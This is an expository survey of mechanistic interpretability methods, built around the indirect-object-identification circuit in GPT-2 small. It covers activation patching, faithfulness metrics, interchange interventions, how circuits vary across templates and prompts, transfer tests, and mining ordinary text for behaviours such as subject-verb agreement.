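# Corpus examples, model-generated prompts and single prompts as alternatives to hand-written task templates in interpretability

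## What is a task template, and what does it make possible?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. To study a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, researchers usually begin with one narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They gather prompts that produce this behaviour, run the model on them, and change its internal values to find out which parts the behaviour depends on.

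Most of these studies take their prompts from a *task template*, a fixed sentence frame with slots that the researcher fills from word lists to make many prompts that pose the same problem. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, describe building such a synthetic dataset as the first step of the current workflow. Users of *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for the same kind of work, still declare templates over the columns of a dataset, and the toolkit fills them in row by row. For some public datasets, it can also infer the roles of the columns without a hand-written template.

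Other researchers have started to use corpus examples, model-generated prompts or single prompts instead of templates. What they gain and lose depends on what the template provided, which is easiest to see by going through one templated study in detail.

### The IOI task

*Indirect object identification* (IOI) is one of the most studied tasks in interpretability. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

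GPT-2 small splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, at each token position. Twelve *layers* read from this stream and add to it in sequence. Each layer has twelve *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then brings over a weighted mix of information from their positions. The rest of the layer is an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

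Wang and colleagues wrote 15 frames for the dataset. One is "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A", where the model has to supply the final A. Each frame comes in two name orders. BABA is the order just shown, and ABBA swaps the first two names, so the sentence about Mary and John is an ABBA prompt. Using both orders matters because on BABA prompts alone a model could succeed by always repeating the second name in the prompt. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, the places and objects came from a hand-made list of 20 common words, and every word had to be a single token. With 9,900 ordered pairs of names, 15 frames and two orders, there are 297,000 possible prompts before varying the places and objects.

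Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits, called the *logit difference*, averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object. Most IOI experiments track this difference.

A person could solve every one of these prompts by finding the names in the sentence, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 small does anything similar internally.

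### Patching, circuits and faithfulness

Their main tool is one of a family of experiments called *activation patching*. It requires a second prompt, the *counterfactual prompt*, that differs from the original in one relevant respect. For the running example, it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores the output of, say, one attention head. They then run the model on the original prompt, replacing that head's output with the stored one and recomputing everything downstream. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head was carrying information about which name repeats. If it doesn't change, the head probably didn't contribute, though another head may have compensated for it.

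One could also disable a head by setting its output to zero, but later parts of the model may never have received a zero from it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, prefer counterfactual prompts because a component then takes only values that it produces on some input. They also point out that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces one name with a random name, the experiment measures how the model tells the right name from a random one, which is a different problem from producing the right name. Their IOI set has 43 frames, 166 first names and eight fixed counterfactuals for each prompt.

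Wang and colleagues patched backwards from the output to find a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. It contains 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which match the three steps of the human rule. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on the information that the name has occurred before, and where. S-Inhibition Heads, active at the end of the sentence, use this information to reduce the next group's attention to "John". That group, the Name Mover Heads, then puts most of its attention on "Mary" and copies that name into the output.

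Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which they call *faithfulness*. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each frame because the sixth token may be a verb in one frame and a name in another, and averaging over both would have mixed up grammar that the circuit is not responsible for. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, keeping 87% of it.

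Mueller and colleagues use a version that puts circuits on a common scale:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score on the task, such as the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. The ratio is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the disabled model and 1 when it scores the same as the full model. If the empty circuit scored zero on IOI, the 26 heads would get 3.10 / 3.56, the same 87%. The ratio can rise above 1 because GPT-2 small contains heads that push against the right answer, and a circuit without them can outscore the whole model. Because a larger circuit usually does better, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and takes the area under the curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP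 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that scored its entries this way.

A high score is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out several of their groups of heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they proposed. They found its weakness with a different test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The smaller circuit did worse when they removed whole groups of heads, but both circuits failed badly when they searched for the most damaging removals.

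Finding 26 heads by hand took a lot of patient work, so newer methods score every connection automatically. A connection, or *edge*, runs from the output of one component $u$ to the input of a later one $v$. Patching the edges one at a time needs a separate run for each, and most methods therefore use an estimate:

$$g_x(e) \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v\, m(x)$$

The first factor is the difference between $u$'s output on the counterfactual prompt and its output on the original prompt $x$. The second is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when the input to $v$ changes. The method averages these estimates over all prompts in the dataset $D$,

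$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} g_x(e),$$

and builds the circuit from the edges with the largest averages.

Both formulas depend on the template. The subtraction works position by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens, which *CircuitKIT* enforces before scoring. The average also needs each position to play the same role in every prompt, because it treats the edge at the tenth token of one prompt as the same as the edge at the tenth token of the next. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, note that IOI meets this requirement only partly: its frames differ in length, but all share five roles (the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention, and the last token).

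Most automatic methods avoid the problem by adding up an edge's scores across all positions, but the scores can almost cancel out if the edge helps at one token and hurts at another. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues compared a ranking affected by this cancellation with one that was not, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. When they kept the method fixed and changed only the sample of prompts, 3.9% differed.

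### One interchange, worked by hand

A circuit shows where a computation happens but not which computation it is, so two researchers could agree on the 26 heads and still disagree about the rule. Researchers can state the rule precisely as a *high-level causal model*, a human-readable algorithm made of variables and rules, proposed as a description of what the network computes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define these models formally, giving each variable a range of possible values and a mechanism that sets its value from the others.

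For IOI, the inputs are the three names in order, and one intermediate variable, $P$, records which of the first two names the third repeats. The output is the other of those two names. In the running example, the names are Mary, John, John, so $P = 2$ and the output is Mary.

An *interchange intervention* sets an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, in both the network and the high-level model, and compares their outputs. Suppose the base is the running example and the source is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". On the source, $P = 1$. If we set $P$ to 1 on the base and keep its names, the algorithm outputs the name in the other (second) place, "John".

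The candidate for $P$ in the network is the output of the four S-Inhibition Heads at the last word. The researcher runs GPT-2 small on the source, stores those four outputs, writes them into the run on the base, and runs the remaining layers. When Wang and colleagues did this across their dataset, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. On a typical pair, the network now favours John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary, so the two levels agree.

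That one agreement does not prove much, because "John" is also the correct answer to the source prompt, so patching in anything that carried that answer would have given the same result. An algorithm that stores the repeated name itself, instead of its place, and outputs whichever name is not the stored one would also pass. Telling the two algorithms apart requires sources in which place and name vary independently. The values below are averages from the same set of experiments; positive values favour Mary.

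| Names in the source prompt | If the heads carry the place | If the heads carry the name | Measured logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John | John | −3.16 |
| John, Mary, John | John | Mary | −0.99 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | John | 1.77 |

In the second row, the right answer to both the base and the source is Mary, but the place rule correctly predicts that mixing them will produce John. The name rule gets the last two rows wrong.

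*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) turns this kind of table into a number, the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{P\leftarrow P(s)}(b) = M_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

Each pair consists of a base $b$ and a source $s$. $H$ is the high-level model, $M$ is the network, and $h$ is the part of the network that supposedly holds $P$. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If we treat the three averages as single outputs, the place rule scores 3 out of 3 and the name rule scores 1 out of 3. Calling one model an abstraction of another requires more than a high IIA on one variable.

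Still, the place rule is incomplete. If the heads carried only the place, the first two rows would show the same value, but they are more than two logits apart. Wang and colleagues found that a weighted sum fits well: 2.31 times the place signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when inverted. Mueller and colleagues accordingly gave their IOI causal model two variables and a numerical output, and they score it by squared error instead of IIA. Their best method left a mean squared error of about 2.1 for the name variable and 2.2 for the place variable, so its prediction for a typical prompt is off by roughly one and a half logits. Some of that error may come from looking in slightly the wrong part of the heads. But the rule clearly fits averages better than single prompts, even on data designed to make it fit well.

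A correct algorithm can also fail the test because the researcher swaps the wrong part of the network. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a two-input network that computes logical AND perfectly. With the base (false, true) and the source (true, true), swapping the first variable makes the algorithm output "true", but swapping the network's first hidden unit gives an output of about −0.26, which counts as "false". This happens because the network spreads both inputs over two hidden units, at an angle of 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes that rotation before swapping, the network and the algorithm give the same output after every interchange.

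### What the template secures, and what it leaves open

The most obvious benefit of a template is that positions line up across prompts, which García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo give as the main reason for using one. A template also makes clean counterfactuals easy to write, since one can change who gives the drink by changing a single slot. When Mueller and colleagues added real grade-school science questions to their benchmark, the questions had no common frame, so the counterfactuals could change only their format, for example by reordering the answer options, and not their content.

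A template can also guarantee that the answer is one token, so that a single logit difference measures whether the model succeeds. For example, in a related task the prompt gives the year a war began, and the model has to supply a later year for its end. GPT-2 small encodes some years, such as 1700, as one token and most others as two, so the task uses only years that split into a century and a two-digit remainder. Mueller and colleagues did not search for arithmetic circuits in two of their four models because those models encode every digit as a separate token, which meant that the answers were not guaranteed to be one token.

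The template also makes one algorithm well defined on every input. The variable $P$ has a value on all 297,000 name-and-frame combinations, because every one of them contains two different names and then repeats one. Most sentences don't fit this pattern, and a small change to the prompt can break it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occur twice. The three-step rule then eliminates both names and has none left to output. GPT-2 small still produces an answer, but it ranks the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the original prompts. The added length alone doesn't explain this, since inserting a sentence that repeats the subject instead lowers the error rate to 0.4%.

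A template gives researchers precision because they choose in advance which inputs count, but no IOI prompt comes from a text that somebody wrote for a purpose other than the experiment. The concern here is *ecological validity*, which for language models is the degree to which findings on test prompts hold for the text a model processes in ordinary use. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term in the 1940s for something narrower, how reliably a cue that reaches the senses indicates a fact about the surroundings. He also argued that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Later psychologists used the term for how far a laboratory finding holds in everyday life.

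Wang and colleagues reasonably defend the narrow approach by comparing it to biology, where researchers learn a great deal from a few model organisms. They argue that a detailed account of one crisp task in one model may likewise reveal mechanisms that turn up elsewhere. The heads that copy names or detect repetition may well operate far outside IOI. But biologists can check their findings in other species, and the equivalent check here needs prompts that were not generated from the template. Haklay and colleagues, whose method needs some shared structure to average over, say that realistic datasets are much less regular than the usual templates.

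Researchers have tried three alternatives to hand-written templates. Some collect *corpus-mined examples*, which are passages from existing text that show the behaviour under study. Others have a language model write many differently worded prompts that pose the same problem. Others look for a *per-prompt circuit* by tracing the computation behind a single prompt, without averaging over any others.

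## Does a circuit found with one template hold for other wordings?

Researchers can test how much a circuit depends on its template while still writing prompts by hand. They keep the task but change the wording, then either run the original circuit on the new prompts or search for a new circuit and compare it with the original. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) does both with the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

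They wanted prompts on which the three-step rule should fail. The DoubleIO variant inserts a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" after "When Mary and John went to the store", so that both names are repeated, as in the altered prompts of Wang and colleagues. The TripleIO variant also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the right answer, Mary, the most repeated name in the prompt. The table gives average logit differences on 200 prompts of each type.

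| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model's score drops as the correct name is repeated more times in the prompt, but the original circuit's score barely falls. On TripleIO, the circuit scores more than two and a half times as high as the full model.

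Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. They replace everything outside the circuit with its average value, and in the original circuit only the second mention of the subject has a working connection to the heads that detect repetition. This is harmless on ordinary IOI prompts, where no other name repeats. In DoubleIO, "Mary" also repeats, and in the full model one of the S-Inhibition Heads attends to the second "Mary" about as much as to the second "John", which misleads the model. Isolating the circuit disables the connection from the second "Mary", so the same head attends mostly to "John" and suppresses it, and the circuit answers correctly.

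They then searched for new circuits with Wang and colleagues' method, measuring the effect of every head in the model, and found the same 26 heads for both variants. They had to add only connections to bring the circuits' performance close to the model's. DoubleIO needed 10, running from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token Heads and to the Previous Token Heads, which copy information from one word to the next. TripleIO needed 20 because it has two extra mentions of "Mary". The enlarged circuits kept 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

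The evidence that the heads are reused is solid. The figures for shared connections (92% and 85%) are less informative, since Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and only added to it. The variants are also mild, with extra sentences inserted between the two halves of an otherwise unchanged template, so the heads could work as before with one more name to process. Small details of the prompt still mattered, as the model and the DoubleIO circuit both performed better when the indirect object came first in the sentence, probably because one Previous Token Head attends mainly to whichever name appears first.

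### Changing the frame itself

Results were very different with a more varied set of templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) ran 1,000 prompts per task, in different templates, through GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which is from a family of open models with public training data. The tasks were IOI, the task about the years of a war, and *subject–verb agreement*, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They scored every edge separately for each prompt, instead of averaging the scores over a dataset, and built one circuit per prompt. This let them check whether prompts from the same template produce similar circuits.

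The scoring method matters here because noisy scores would make any two circuits look different. The simplest estimate multiplies one gradient by the total change in a component's output. Wu and colleagues instead move the input from the counterfactual prompt to the original one in $K$ small steps (200 in these experiments) and add up the effect of each step:

$$I(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{e}\, m(x^k)\cdot\big(a_e^{k+1}-a_e^{k}\big)$$

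Here $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps, $a_e^k$ is the value that edge $e$ carries then, and $m$ is the task score. EAP-IG, a widely used earlier method, averages the gradients over all the steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's value, as if that value changed by the same amount at every step. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same data and found that the circuits from their method agreed across samples at least as well as those from EAP-IG.

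One study measured the overlap between circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one, which ranges from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped heavily, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The circuits also varied with the template on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

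The agreement templates differ in more than wording, though. In "The farmer next to the teachers", the verb has to agree with the first noun, and the counterfactual prompt changes that noun. In "The books that the farmer", the verb has to agree with the second noun, and the counterfactual changes that one instead. A person would say the same rule applies to both, but a model might well need different connections to carry a noun's number across four words than to read it off the word just before the verb. That could explain part of the split, but the split is still a problem for anyone who follows the usual practice of pooling such templates and averaging the scores.

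Wu and colleagues conclude from this that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can express the task in endlessly many templates. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. As a possible remedy, they also tried models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights at zero, which have smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models. But on one of the two coding tasks they tried, overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the increase may only reflect that sparser models have fewer parts for circuits to use.

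Ordinary paraphrase seems to affect a circuit much less. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text, for example by rating a sentence from 1 to 5. Their circuits came from fixed rating prompts, so they rewrote the instructions for three datasets and traced the circuits again in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For example, they changed "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence".

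For comparison, they split the data for a task into two random halves, found a circuit on each, and measured the overlap. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the circuits for the old and new instructions in Qwen2.5-7B had a Jaccard index of 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for two halves of the same data and less than 0.05 for random edges. Rewording the instruction therefore changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample did. Renaming the field labels as well, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:", reduced the overlap noticeably.

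How reassuring this is depends on how much the top edges change when the prompts are simply resampled. When Feldhus and colleagues compared the 100 strongest edges, two halves of the grammaticality data had an overlap of 0.76 in Qwen2.5-7B but 0.35 in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma, a reworded prompt could therefore do as well as resampling and still change most of the top edges. Feldhus and colleagues also averaged over many prompts before comparing, which removes the prompt-by-prompt differences that Wu and colleagues were looking for.

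The two results are compatible. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the text being judged, its label or its place in the prompt, whereas the agreement templates change which word the answer depends on. Renaming a label falls in between, because it is trivial for a human reader but replaces a token that the model may use to track its position in the prompt.

### Different edges, same computation

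All of these comparisons count edges, but circuits with different edges can do a task in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and the frame fixed and changed only how common the words were. The circuits they got looked different but could replace one another. They call this *phantom specialization*.

The task was pure copying. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and then the same five words again. The model has to output the target, since it followed those five words the first time. The words' meanings don't matter, so they can be rare or common without changing the task.

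Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the Pile, the text EleutherAI used to train its Pythia models, and sorted the words into frequency bands. The main data came from four bands, each with 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three datasets per condition and searched for a circuit on each, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time and puts an edge back if its removal changes the model's output too much.

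At first the circuits seemed to specialize by frequency. Circuits for rare words were consistently bigger in the four larger models. The share of edges common to all five conditions fell from 66% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was reliable but small, at most 0.03 on the Jaccard index, and about as large as the variation between runs.

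To find out whether the extra edges did anything special, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added the ones that only a single band had. They then measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. If the added edges were specialized for rare words, they should help much less with common ones. The ratio between the two gains, which they call *transfer efficiency*, is

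$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on band } b}$$

It was 81% in Pythia-70M and between 93% and 97% in the larger models. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by only one to three points. So the band-specific edges were useful in general, not just for their own bands.

The other tests supported the same conclusion. A core of the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. In three searches on fresh samples from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared all three times, yet a circuit from one sample did as well on the test prompts of another. Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on the full models, swapping the internal state at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the models above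 70M, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between same-band and cross-band pairs.

Band-specific edges still had a small advantage, helping their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. This gap nearly disappeared when the researchers set disabled edges to zero instead of to their values on a counterfactual prompt. But in the three largest models, zeroing cut accuracy to almost nothing, which left little room for a gap. Replacing disabled edges with their averages was less disruptive, and it also showed no significant advantage.

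The result also depends on which connections the test keeps. Suppose a circuit includes just one of the connections leaving an attention head. An *edge-level* test keeps only that connection, whereas a *source-level* test, which many studies use, keeps every connection leaving the head, including those the search discarded. For the edges common to all five conditions, Makou and colleagues found that source-level testing raised accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. In the largest model, most of the apparent success of these shared edges therefore came from other connections.

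To check that their method could also detect different computations, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and removing MLPs did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same search and tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −6%.

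This control is convincing within its limits, but two rules that use separate kinds of component are about as easy to tell apart as mechanisms can be. The same tests might miss a subtler difference in a real language model. Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement with another 75 circuits, and transfer efficiency was again high, at 94% to 99%. Only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, for the band on which they had found the circuit.

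They also say that they did not look for specialization at the level of token positions or features (directions in a component's activations that stand for recognisable properties). ACDC makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so if rare and common words use the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit keeps the edge everywhere and the tests miss the difference. The tests would also miss two computations that use different features in the same component. The models do process rare words differently in at least one way, because their prediction settles 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones.

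None of this refutes the template results, because the main experiments varied only the words, not the sentence frame. Changing the frame moves words to new positions and can change which word matters, and position is one of the levels these tests don't cover. The closest test of a new frame was a side experiment on Pythia-160M that dropped the ten filler words. The circuits for the long and short prompts had an overlap of 0.54, but each kept 96% to 97% of its accuracy on the other kind of prompt, and the copying rule was the same. On IOI, where templates differ in things like the order of the names, Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the circuits for single prompts cluster into families. Makou and colleagues claim only that a difference in edges is too little evidence for a difference in mechanism, not that all such variation is phantom.

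### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately found different sets of edges in GPT-2 small that can do the same task. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They looked for what they call *sheaves*, circuits that can do the task with every other edge set to zero, not just replaced with an average or counterfactual value.

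On IOI, Chen and colleagues found two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of roughly 32,500. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They had 96 edges in common, a Jaccard index of 0.04, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. When Chen and colleagues collected 20 sheaves this way, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf appeared in all of them, and the average accuracy was still 99.6%. When they dropped the penalty and used different random starting points instead, the sheaves shared 20 edges out of 6,560.

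Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, which should not matter. With a gradient-based method, swapping the names in the IOI prompts was enough to change the circuit, even though the task stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues also found a sheaf with just three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in the second half of the network, and from that head to the output. Alone, it gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. These edges looked essential only because the dataset pooled two templates, the name orders ABBA and BABA. On the pooled prompts, removing the edges from the sheaves already found cut average accuracy to 52%, about as good as guessing, and new searches that had to avoid all three edges produced nothing above 80%. When they separated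 the prompts by name order, they found small, accurate sheaves for each order without any of the three edges.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realizations of a task, all present while the model runs normally. Their experiments support the claim that there are many realizations better than the claim that all of them are present in normal runs. After they removed the first of the two IOI sheaves, the model failed the task, scoring 46%, although the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289. Either the 96 edges the sheaves share matter a great deal, or the second sheaf works properly only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the model could do the task through the second sheaf but wouldn't normally do so.

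Part of the variation between circuits also comes from a loose criterion for correctness. A sheaf only has to score one name above another, and many arrangements can do that. Chen and colleagues ran a different search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the search only had to get the task right, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06. When it had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34, so the stricter objective narrowed the range of circuits but still allowed more than one.

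### What a transfer test adds

A *transfer test* runs a circuit found on one set of prompts on another set and compares it with the circuit found on that other set. Edge overlap is a poor substitute for this test. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested 136 pairs of prompt variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The median overlap was nearly the same for two-way pairs (0.54) and one-way pairs (0.55).

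A Jaccard index is symmetric, so it cannot show when transfer works in only one direction. In the copying task, Pythia-1.4B circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges that the others used. Size also limits what successful transfer can prove, because the complete model transfers to every prompt it can handle, and a big enough circuit might work on two templates because it contains a separate mechanism for each. Transfer is more informative when the circuits are small and of similar size, and when the test keeps only the selected edges.

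The original IOI circuit seems to transfer very well to TripleIO if the score is only how often it finds the right name, but it is a poor account of the model there. Average faithfulness can hide a similar problem on the original prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared four IOI circuits with GPT-2 small prompt by prompt, including the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. The hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 but reproduced only 15% of the model's errors. A new wording often leads the model to make new errors, so a transfer test should check whether the circuit makes the same ones.

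Another reason faithfulness is erratic on single prompts is that its denominator, the full model's response to the difference between the original prompt and the counterfactual, is close to zero on some of them. Wu and colleagues give an example from the agreement task in which a 31-edge circuit missed a perfect score of 1 by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by around 80. They found that these extreme scores come mostly from dividing by a small number, not from a large gap between the circuit's output and the model's. It is safer to compare outputs directly, or to average over a template before dividing.

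A transfer test can separate the three-edge sheaf from other circuits that are equally accurate on one template. Wang and colleagues classified the sheaf's attention head as one that lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With almost all of its other inputs set to zero, the head may lower every name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs, which is enough to solve IOI because the wrong name occurs twice. If so, the sheaf should fail on DoubleIO, where both names occur twice but the full GPT-2 small still picks the right one about 89% of the time.

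A larger-scale version of the same question is whether a circuit from one of the two groups of agreement templates would work on prompts from the other. Wu and colleagues came close to testing this in one case. They took a circuit that encourages plural verbs on one prompt and patched it while the model processed another prompt, and the model shifted towards singular verbs. They could not have predicted this from low overlap, since the two IOI sheaves that Chen and colleagues found barely overlap and both pick the right name every time.

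## How is a known behaviour or component studied in ordinary text?

Researchers wrote every prompt in the transfer tests above for the experiment. If they already know which behaviour or component they want to study, they can look for it in existing text instead. They can search a corpus for the behaviour with a rule, such as a pattern or a grammatical parser, or disable a component and collect the passages where the model's predictions get worse.

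### Searching with a rule

Searching with a rule is older than most work on circuits. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied subject–verb agreement in LSTMs, networks that process a text word by word and were standard before transformers. They searched Wikipedia for sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off just before the verb, and trained a network to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. The original verb gives the answer, so nobody has to label the sentences or find the subject. They collected about 1.35 million problems this way and kept 90% for testing.

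The network got only 0.83% of the test problems wrong, but most of the problems were easy. A network that received only the nouns got about 95% right. The hard cases contain an *attractor*, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6% with four attractors. Few sentences in the corpus have even one attractor, so the network would have looked almost perfect on a random sample of a few hundred, and the test set had to be much larger.

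Mined sentences also contain clues unrelated to the behaviour. In a sentence about dogs in the neighbourhood that bark, a model can choose the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without using the grammar. To measure how much this matters, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, took sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text annotated with grammatical structure, and kept agreement patterns with at least three words between the two agreeing words. They then replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, in effect turning each sentence into a small template. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

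In English, the LSTMs trained by Gulordava and colleagues chose the right form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense versions. The drop was similar in Italian and twice as large in Hebrew, so part of the success on real sentences came from learned associations between words. The English figures are uncertain, though, because the search found only 41 suitable sentences in two patterns. Between the original and nonsense versions, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% in one pattern and rose from 67.5% to 82.5% in the other. Gulordava and colleagues suspect that some of the original sentences were ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need/needs".

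A rule can also be looser than the behaviour it is meant to find. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) used sequences of random tokens to find *induction* heads, which predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Xu then checked the heads on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, keeping the positions where the next token had already appeared in the passage. This rule includes true induction, but also any repeated "the", even if the word before it is different.

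### Ranking text by what a head does

You can only write a rule for a behaviour you can describe in advance. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) started from a component instead. GPT-2 small has two "negative" heads, which make the correct name less likely on IOI. Wang and colleagues had guessed that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* studied one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on OpenWebText.

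They measured the head's effect on the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. They replaced the head's output with its average (*mean ablation*) and recorded how much the loss rose at each position. They then sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss.

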